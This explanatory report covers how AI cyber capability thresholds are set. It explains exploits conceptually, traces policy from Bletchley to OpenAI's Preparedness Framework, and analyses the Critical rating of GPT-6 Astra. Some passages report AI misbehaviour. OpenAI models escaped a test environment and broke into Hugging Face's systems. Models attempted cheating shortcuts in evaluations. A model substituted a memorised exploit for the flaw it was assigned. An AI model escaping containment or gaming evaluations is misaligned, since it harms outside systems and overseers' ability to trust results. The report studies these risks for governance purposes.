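# Capability thresholds for AI in cyber-offence and cyber-defence, and how they are set

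## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold specifies in advance what an artificial intelligence (AI) model must be able to do, or help someone do, for specified duties to begin. The duties usually fall on the company that built the model, which may have to run further tests, add safeguards, limit who can use the model, or withhold it altogether. Developers began to include these thresholds in their safety policies in 2023, and computer security soon became a standard subject. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry body, which includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has published a policy that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

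Thresholds for cyber capability are hard to set because the skill is dual-use, meaning that defenders and attackers both need it. For example, both must find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Imagine a program called Tern, which hospitals use to open scanned documents. Every document begins with a title, and Tern sets aside 64 bytes of memory for it. The programmer forgot to check the length. A title of 300 bytes spills into the neighbouring memory and Tern crashes. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to break a system's security. (The US standards institute's glossary entry, NIST's *vulnerability*, is wider and includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls.)

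The crash alone does little harm. But Tern stores the address of the instructions it will run next close to the title. An attacker who works out which bytes of the title overwrite that address can make Tern run instructions hidden in the document, and so take control of the computer when a clerk opens it. The doctored document is an exploit, a working method of using the vulnerability. Turning the crash into an exploit can take far more skill than causing the crash.

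As long as Tern's makers do not know of the flaw, it is a zero-day, and no patch (a corrected version of the program) can exist. Attackers prize zero-days for that reason, and use them more than they used to. Google's threat researchers found that in 2018 the first attacks came an average of 63 days after a patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an estimate that in 2025 they came an average of seven days before it.

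Suppose an honest researcher finds Tern's flaw first. In the process that the coordination centre CERT/CC describes, the researcher reports the flaw to the vendor, the report is checked for accuracy and ranked against other reports, a remedy is written and tested, the flaw is disclosed publicly, and the remedy is installed. Tern's patch might be one line of code that rejects long titles. A hospital that delays installing it is more exposed than before, because anyone can now compare the old and new versions and find the flaw.

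Another hospital runs the same faulty Tern with modern defences switched on. The operating system loads the program at a random place in memory, so the attacker no longer knows which address to write. A secret value sits in front of the stored address, and Tern shuts down if that value changes. The old exploit now only crashes Tern, so the attacker needs a second flaw that leaks the program's location and the secret value, and must chain the two flaws together. A hardened target is a system with strong, maintained defences like these, such as a current browser or operating system.

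A threshold that restricts every model able to find Tern's flaw restricts the defender's tool as well as the attacker's, because attacker and defender do mostly the same work. Both read the code or feed it malformed documents, and both notice the crash. Both then want to know whether it can lead to control of the machine, the defender because the answer decides how urgent the repair is. Their work differs only when the defender reports the flaw and the attacker sends the document to a hospital.

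### Three kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines capability thresholds as predefined model capabilities at which additional safety measures become necessary. OpenAI's "High" level is an example in cyber, and one way a model can reach it is by automating complete operations against reasonably hardened targets. The threshold describes what the model can do, without specifying how often anyone would use it that way or against whom.

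A risk threshold is a stated level of expected harm, combining likelihood and severity, that someone judges unacceptable. For example, a developer might refuse to release any model that adds more than a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a cyberattack costing $1 billion, which is an expected loss of $1 million a year. To apply this rule, the developer would have to estimate the number of people who would try such an attack and the probabilities that the safeguards fail, that the attack works, and that the damage reaches $1 billion. Because these four estimates are multiplied together, an error of a factor of three in each could make the result wrong by a factor of 81. Published policies are rarely this specific. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from the developer xAI, which counts an attack on critical infrastructure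 as catastrophic above 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage but does not set a limit on its likelihood.

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which legal duties begin. The European Union's AI Act, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations presents systemic risk, a category that includes large-scale cyberattacks. The number is easy to check, but it is the same whether a model was trained on a lot of exploit code or hardly any.

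The Frontier Model Forum ranks compute as the easiest of the three to measure but the poorest guide to danger. Risk is the real concern but the hardest to estimate, and capability falls between them on both counts, which is why developers have mostly settled on it. The Forum also lists outcome thresholds, such as Meta's line at the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. These are closely related to capability thresholds but describe what happens to the victim. Jackson and colleagues point out a drawback of capability thresholds, which is that the same capability may be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another, depending on the defences in place. A model that can exploit Tern is a nuisance if every hospital has installed the patch and a disaster if none has, but a pure capability threshold doesn't distinguish between the two situations.

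### Uplift and autonomy

Most cyber thresholds concern either uplift or autonomy. Uplift is how much better a person does with the model than with the other tools available. Autonomy is the model carrying out the task with no person guiding each step. The Forum finds that its members are converging on an uplift threshold for models that significantly help people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and an autonomy threshold for models that can run a whole attack without human intervention.

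Tutor and Operator are two hypothetical models. Tutor answers questions. When a beginner who has stumbled on Tern's crash pastes in the error message, Tutor explains what went wrong in memory, suggests the next experiment and corrects the beginner's mistakes, and after a week the exploit works. When Tutor attempts the task on its own, it loses track of what it is doing after a dozen steps. Operator needs nothing from its user beyond the name of a hospital and an instruction to break in.

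Operator also gives uplift, since it lets someone carry out attacks they otherwise couldn't. A threshold based on uplift would therefore cover both models. But an evaluator who tests models by running them unattended would see Tutor fail and clear it, even though it turns beginners into experts. The harm from the two models also grows differently. Each attack with Tutor takes a person a week, while the number of attacks with Operator depends on how much computing power its user can pay for.

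Real models mix the two, and a measure of one is a poor substitute for the other. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours each to break into identical copies of a network, which is called penetration testing when the owner has agreed to it. Half had an AI coding agent and half had no AI. Participants were scored on the number and severity of the weaknesses they demonstrated, and those with the agent averaged 66 points, against 27 for those without it. The same agent working alone scored 76, but it never got past the outer zone that faces the internet. By contrast, 13 of the 20 assisted participants demonstrated weaknesses on the internal machines, as did 3 of the 20 unassisted. The solo result comes from one run with one model, so it is weak evidence about agents in general, but it shows that whether an agent does better alone or with a person can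 depend on the measure used.

### How evaluators test for capability

The oldest format is the capture-the-flag puzzle. The tester hides a string of characters, called the flag, in a small isolated system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. A computer can grade the result, so the tests are easy to repeat. They are also artificial, because there is always a flag to find. Solutions to public puzzles may have been in the model's training data, and many puzzles are now too easy. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested Anthropic's Claude Code agent on a series of puzzles, using prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The agent solved each puzzle in under an hour, and the whole series cost less than $20.

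Exploit-writing benchmarks start from a crash like Tern's. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 real vulnerabilities from ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system. For each, the model receives the source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and must turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. The model proves the break-in by retrieving a flag, and a second AI agent checks that it used the intended flaw. With two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. Switching on standard defences cut success rates substantially, but not to zero. Because these defences can be switched on or off, the benchmark is a fair test of the step from soft to hardened targets. It does not test whether a model can find flaws, because each task supplies one.

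A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must complete a long series of steps. In The Last Ones, a range that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses, the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps, which include scouting the network, stealing passwords and moving from machine to machine. Ranges are closer to a real intrusion than puzzles are, but AISI's two ranges are small networks with nobody defending them, and the model starts with a foothold already in place, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Newer designs add a defender. In one exercise in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the defender gets 30 minutes to prepare before the attacking agent starts.

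In an expert-led assessment, or red-team exercise, security professionals work with the model directly and follow up whatever looks promising. They can test it on software whose flaws are not already known and judge whether a flaw it reports is new and serious, which no automatic grader does well. The results are harder to compare, because two teams with different instincts may reach different conclusions about the same model, and readers have little way to tell which is right.

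Controlled uplift trials randomly give some participants access to a model and compare their performance with that of participants who don't have it. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run for AISI with 157 participants. On the easiest chain of tasks, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Trials are the only one of these methods that measures uplift directly, but they are slow. This one began in September 2025, and RAND published it in May 2026. A month later, a study by Sperisen and colleagues found that newer models, running as agents rather than chatbots, succeeded on the puzzles that the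 trial's participants had failed to solve. Both the newer models and the switch to agents contributed to the different result, but the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the tester prompted it badly, provided the wrong tools or stopped too soon. Evaluators try to rule out these other explanations through elicitation, which means working to bring out the most that a model can do. Much of this effort goes into the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute, according to research cited in AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. This is another reason why a compute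 threshold can miss the capabilities it is meant to catch.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the test's token budget. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write, and testers cap their number to save money. Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose by roughly the same amount each time the cap doubled. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the gain per doubling is constant, it is a little over five percentage points. With a threshold of 20%, the same model would fall short at 10 million tokens, with about 17% success, and cross at about 14 million. At AISI's prices, even a 50-million-token run cost about $10 on average. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that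 in later tests no model finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens.

It is sensible for testers to try as hard as the likely attackers would to draw out a model's capabilities. A criminal with one subscription and a state agency with a data centre will get different performance out of the same model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers partly on whether they can justify a claim to have matched the likely attackers' effort.

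The lower bound holds only if the model solved the task without recalling a memorised solution or using a forbidden shortcut to reach the flag. Every model that AISI examined for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried such shortcuts at least some of the time, so AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing a score.

### Five questions

Cyber thresholds in two regimes can have little in common except the name. They can differ in what the regime measures, where the line lies, who decides that a model has crossed it, what happens then, and how the line changes.

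The measure a threshold uses, such as uplift, autonomy or the cruder measure of compute, determines which tests count as evidence. The threshold's level is often vaguer than it looks. Jackson and colleagues complain that developers rely on words such as "meaningful" and "material" without defining them. The AI company Magic is an exception, having set one of its thresholds at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days.

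A vaguely worded threshold gives whoever applies it the power to decide what counts as crossing it. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a single evaluation will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would. Somebody has to weigh the evidence, and a developer doing so for its own model has a financial interest in the result.

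Refusals and monitoring are the common safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, but a model that refuses all work on exploits also refuses to help Tern's makers. Trusted access addresses this by giving only vetted defenders a model's strongest cyber functions. None of these safeguards works for an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. Any duty that applies to such a model therefore has to take effect before release.

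A threshold based on uplift can shift even if its wording stays the same, because uplift is measured against the other tools available, and those tools improve. Jackson and colleagues object to the habit of comparing each new model with earlier AI systems when the baseline could be a person working without AI. If earlier systems are the baseline, a developer could release a long series of models, each slightly more useful to an attacker than the last, without ever crossing its own threshold.

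## From bias, misinformation and copyright to severe misuse

Cyberattacks barely featured in the first official texts on AI. In April 2019 the European Commission's expert group published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, whose seven requirements included privacy, transparency and non-discrimination. Its discussion of security was mainly about protecting AI systems from hackers. The Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to impose duties on the makers of systems that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Large online platforms had signed a separate voluntary code on disinformation in 2018. In the United States, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (October 2022) set out five non-binding principles, two of which covered algorithmic discrimination and data privacy.

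These texts suited the systems of their day, because a company built a model for one purpose, such as ranking job applicants, and a regulator could attach duties to that purpose. Chatbots made this harder, because the same model can draft a cover letter, screen the applicants and write an exploit. They also made copyright a prominent dispute, since developers had trained them on books and articles without asking the owners. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this in December 2023.

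### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Their joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), covers older and newer concerns in separate passages. Bias, privacy and fairness come under AI in general, and the signatories called all of these issues critically important. Cybersecurity and biotechnology come under "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and disinformation comes under both. The declaration's closing agenda for further work covers only frontier risk.

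Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an executive order that combined reporting duties for the largest models with instructions on discrimination and privacy. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Thresholds entered the summit process in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and Korean governments announced. Each company promised to state the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose that level, and publish the result before the next summit, in France in February 2025. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could define their thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the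 setting in which people use the model, as long as the thresholds were specific enough to check whether a model had crossed them.

The companies could also choose the risks. The commitments name no severe risks and mention cybersecurity only as protection for the companies' own unreleased models. The next day, in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU named two capabilities that could pose severe risks: helping people acquire chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. They did not name cyberattacks. The ministers hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds ready for the French summit, but the statement from that summit contained none, and neither the UK nor the United States signed it. Cyber thresholds have come more from developers than from the summits. OpenAI, for example,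 had published its own five months before Seoul.

### New names for two institutes

On 14 February 2025, days after the French summit, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs the cyber range called The Last Ones. In its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

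It is hard to tell how much this changed. Kyle said that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But Meyer (2025) reported in Fortune that the institute had also worked partly on misinformation and bias. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported a complaint from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that harms the government had promised to tackle through its own institute might now go unaddressed. The AI Now Institute worried instead that the government's institute would be working with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory on models that have security weaknesses of their own.

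Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination. So the government was still working on bias, but in another office. Supporting remedies for bias is different from testing frontier models for it, though, and some of that testing may have stopped.

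In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick's plan to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre would also look for "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems, so manipulation remained a concern, but only in foreign products. Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. Lutnick's remarks about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", reported by CIO Dive, fit that reading, but the centre's list of risks fits it less well because severe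 misuse stayed at the top.

By November 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, as Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI's rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The centre's staff were reporting informally to the White House, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, which leaves outsiders with little way to check its judgements. An executive order of June 2026 in any case makes the National Security Agency responsible for a classified cyber threshold.

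### OpenAI drops persuasion

In 2023 OpenAI treated persuasion, like hacking, as a possible source of catastrophe, and told the UK summit that it intended to track both. In a statement to the US Senate, Madry, who led the work, listed "individualized persuasion" first among four priority risks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023. Its four categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, each with levels from low to critical. A model was at the medium level for persuasion if its output was as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece, at the high level if it could match a "country-wide change agent", and at the critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place,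 so a high persuasion score could block a release even if the model had no hacking ability. The persuasion category also overlapped with cybersecurity because it included tests of social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up passwords or access.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, no longer tracks persuasion. Its "Tracked Categories", which carry thresholds, are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Nuclear weapons moved to a list of "Research Categories", for risks that are not ready for thresholds, which also omits persuasion. Cybersecurity became the pressing tracked category in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capability in a forthcoming model.

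OpenAI instead planned to handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The investigations can begin only once people have the model, whereas the old persuasion category required a judgement before release.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the removal. One was that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions. But so do the problems with hacking, since hospitals have to install their own patches. OpenAI acknowledges this in the same framework by promising to contribute to better cyberdefence policies, yet it keeps a cyber threshold.

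The more important reason was that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. A severe harm must kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2023 definition had a similar threshold for economic damage but referred only to "many individuals" rather than thousands.

### The five criteria

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it says it based partly on Meta's framework:

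- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model (an account of who would do what, and how) leads to harm on the scale of the definition.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021, at the same scale, with the same kind of attacker or at the same cost.
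- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it from following.

The net-new criterion uses a fixed date. This avoids a sliding baseline, in which each model looks harmless compared with the one before.

An attack that shuts down hospitals across a country meets most of these criteria easily. An exploit can lead to a patient's death in a few steps, benchmarks such as ExploitGym measure part of that process, and the machines fail at once. A model that let one person attack every hospital at the same time would be net new. The severity criterion is the hardest to meet. NotPetya, a 2017 Russian attack often called the costliest in history, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, which is well short of hundreds of billions. Cyberattacks still qualify because the criterion requires only a plausible threat model, not a precedent.

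Suppose that hospitals use a model to choose patients for extra care, and it underrates the needs of one ethnic group. This is plausible because a widely used American algorithm did the same to Black patients, as Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019. Correcting it would have raised their share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Nationally, such bias could injure thousands of people, so it might even count as severe. But the harm is hard to call net new, because the algorithm was in use before today's frontier models existed. The harm is also slow, and the hospitals can correct the model, although too late for some patients. The measurability criterion is hard to apply too. Testers can change a patient's race and compare the model's answers, but bias is a fault, and no level of skill marks the point at which it begins.

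Misinformation comes closer to qualifying. If a campaign uses a model to hold private conversations with millions of voters, the result is arguably net new, because in 2021 nobody could afford to argue with each voter separately. The harm from a false story released the night before the vote would be instantaneous and perhaps irremediable. But such harm is hard to measure. An experiment can show that a chatbot changes minds, but the effect on an election also depends on who sees the messages and what the other side does. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous AI safety researcher similarly called persuasion difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with a cyberattack.

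The severity criterion excludes the stolen election for another reason. OpenAI's definition counts deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and even many stolen elections might cause none of these. Misinformation would count if it led thousands of people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic and die.

Copyright infringement is the harm that most clearly doesn't suit a capability threshold. When a developer trains a model on pirated novels, the copying is complete before anyone can test the model, so a capability test reveals little about it. A test can show whether the model recites the novels, but that is a separate complaint. The sums are also too small. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, and it would take more than 130 such settlements to reach $200 billion. Courts can also compensate authors for lost income.

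These verdicts depend on how generously one applies the criteria. OpenAI included AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research, although nobody had yet suffered severe harm from it. It judged the risk plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable", and called the consequences hard to predict. OpenAI could have kept persuasion, at least as a Research Category, if it had been as willing to reason from a possible path to disaster.

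### Slow harms

Specialists disagreed about the removal. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was concerned about the timing, because a company that writes its own list can drop a risk just as its models come close to posing it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary critical of much else in the document, supports the removal. It expresses concern about models that deceive and manipulate, but less about the kind of opinion-changing that OpenAI had been measuring.

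A broader objection is that criteria like these leave out any harm that is spread thinly over many people or builds up over time. For example, a lender's model might overcharge 50 million customers by $400 a year each. That is $20 billion a year, or $200 billion over ten years, which is severe by OpenAI's definition. The same loss from a week of cyberattacks would qualify, but the overcharging would not, because it builds up gradually and the lender can stop it at any time, so the harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

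The best reply is that thresholds are meant for sudden harms. Holding back a model is expensive, and it makes sense mainly when there would be no time to respond after release. By contrast, a regulator has ten years to notice the overcharging, order refunds and fine the lender. A threshold also needs something to measure in advance. If no test result marks when a model becomes dangerous, a company has no principled place to stop and will probably keep releasing models.

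I find this convincing as a reason to keep slow harms out of capability thresholds.

But it works only if a regulator is watching the lender, and Birtwistle's complaint about the UK institute was that nobody had said who would do that.

### What is still in force

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion and the UK institute's treatment of bias fit the idea that AI governance moved from bias to catastrophic risks, but the European Union added the new risks to the old ones. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned social scoring, systems that infer people's race or political opinions from biometric data, and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. The Act also imposes duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

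The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its copyright chapter promise not to bypass paywalls when they collect training data, to respect machine-readable opt-outs and to accept complaints from rights holders. The safety chapter, which applies to the most powerful models, lists harmful manipulation and cyber offence among four risks that developers must always assess. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. By signing the Code, OpenAI agreed to assess in Europe much the same risk that it had removed from its own framework a few months earlier.

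OpenAI's framework never covered copyright, which courts have mostly handled. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the case for $1.5 billion. That November a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce. In January 2026 Universal Music and other publishers brought a new case against Anthropic, seeking more than $3 billion over some 20,000 songs.

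## OpenAI: a model reaches the top cyber threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each category of risk it tracks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for its cyber capabilities, the first time any of its models had reached that threshold in any category. It released the model to the public two days later. Under the framework, OpenAI had committed to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified how to make one safe, so the Astra decision shows how a developer applies its own threshold when doing so is expensive.

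### High and Critical

OpenAI places a model at the High level if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit the scale of cyber operations. A model could do this, for example, by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. OpenAI expects the harm to come from a larger volume of familiar attacks, perhaps enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

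A model is at the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools, it can find zero-days without human intervention and build working exploits for them "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general aim. OpenAI reserves this level for threats "with no ready precedent". With such a model, one person might break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own.

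Both levels are mainly about autonomy. OpenAI's High level for biology is an uplift threshold, because it compares what a novice can do with the model to what the same novice could do with the tools of 2021. The cyber levels include no such comparison, so Tutor, the hypothetical model that turns beginners into capable attackers but cannot finish an attack alone, might stay below High for cyber. OpenAI could still rate Tutor High, since it mentions automation only as an example of how a model might remove bottlenecks, but it gives no other example.

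Neither level contains a number, and OpenAI does not define "many" or "hardened". The relevant figures are in the definition of severe harm, which includes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must assess the remaining risk of such harm before it releases a High or Critical model, but the framework sets no maximum probability.

A High model needs strong security against theft during development and safeguards against misuse before release. Large-scale use inside the company also requires safeguards against misalignment (here, the model taking harmful actions that nobody asked for). For a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards against severe harm during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI had not worked out those safeguards when it published the framework in April 2025, and wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards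 and security controls that met a Critical standard.

### How OpenAI reaches a decision

Testing begins with automated evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance to signal that a model may have reached High or Critical. To match what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use its strongest settings, the best available harness and a version that almost never refuses.

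The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by human experts or tests by an outside organisation. It weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so a score above the indicative threshold does not by itself mean that the model has crossed the capability threshold. If the group concludes that the model has crossed, it reviews a second report, which lists the ways severe harm could still happen and the safeguards against each. It then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards.

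The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. A board committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but the framework gives nobody outside the company that power. The person who decides whether a model is dangerous is therefore also responsible for the company's revenue. Changes to the framework are decided the same way, and OpenAI has promised to review it at least once a year.

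OpenAI seems to have based Astra's Critical rating on judgement, with indicative thresholds playing little part. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives an indicative threshold for each current biology test. On a set of virology questions, for example, the threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert who does better than 80% of other experts. The card gives no such figure for the cyber tests. OpenAI had also retired the two benchmarks it used to assess High cyber capability because its models had become too good for them.

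### From puzzles to Critical

OpenAI's models improved quickly on the older tests. GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Plans to Offer AI Models’ Enhanced Capabilities to Cyberdefense Workers*. In December OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

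OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards. Astra was not involved.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations. A test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, so it made sense to tighten security before the evidence was complete. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra on 3 September.

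### The evidence

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the patch, and tries to write an exploit. It gets partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit if it runs code of its choice in any of five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

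A model can get a perfect score on this benchmark without being perfectly reliable. One success in five attempts is enough, so a model with an 80% chance of success on each attempt would still score 100% about 99 times in 100. OpenAI was more concerned about contamination, since Astra may have seen these public flaws in its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used that instead.

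OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws published after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model achieved code execution much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. It could not have memorised these unpublished flaws, so contamination cannot explain the whole result. However, the test still covers only one piece of software, V8.

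Other tests covered more ground. The last two in the table come from the security company Irregular.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program behaves without its source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
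| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack scenarios at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI's own experts ran the investigation that bears most directly on the Critical definition. They gave Astra the source code of widely used, hardened software, including a browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could divide the work among up to 64 subagents.

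After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to contain an attack, and ran code on the computer itself. The experts then found that this version lacked some protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the names of the products.

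### Does Astra meet the definition?

The evidence for autonomy is good. Astra found the flaws and wrote the exploits, and people intervened mainly to set the goal and to point out that the browser was the wrong version. The evidence that it can do this against hardened targets is mixed. It broke the public release of a hardened browser, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular may have defined hardening more strictly than OpenAI did, or given the model less time and computing power.

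It is harder to say whether the systems were "many" and "critical". Besides the browser and operating system in OpenAI's tests, Irregular reported zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Hospitals and banks depend on all of these. But OpenAI has published no test against an industrial control system or a bank's network, although both feature in the disasters that its safeguards are supposed to prevent. OpenAI also says only that its targets included the browser and operating system, not whether Astra failed against others. Success against these two is therefore weaker evidence about other hardened targets than it would be if OpenAI had picked them at random. In that case, a model able to break only a quarter of such targets would break both one time in sixteen.

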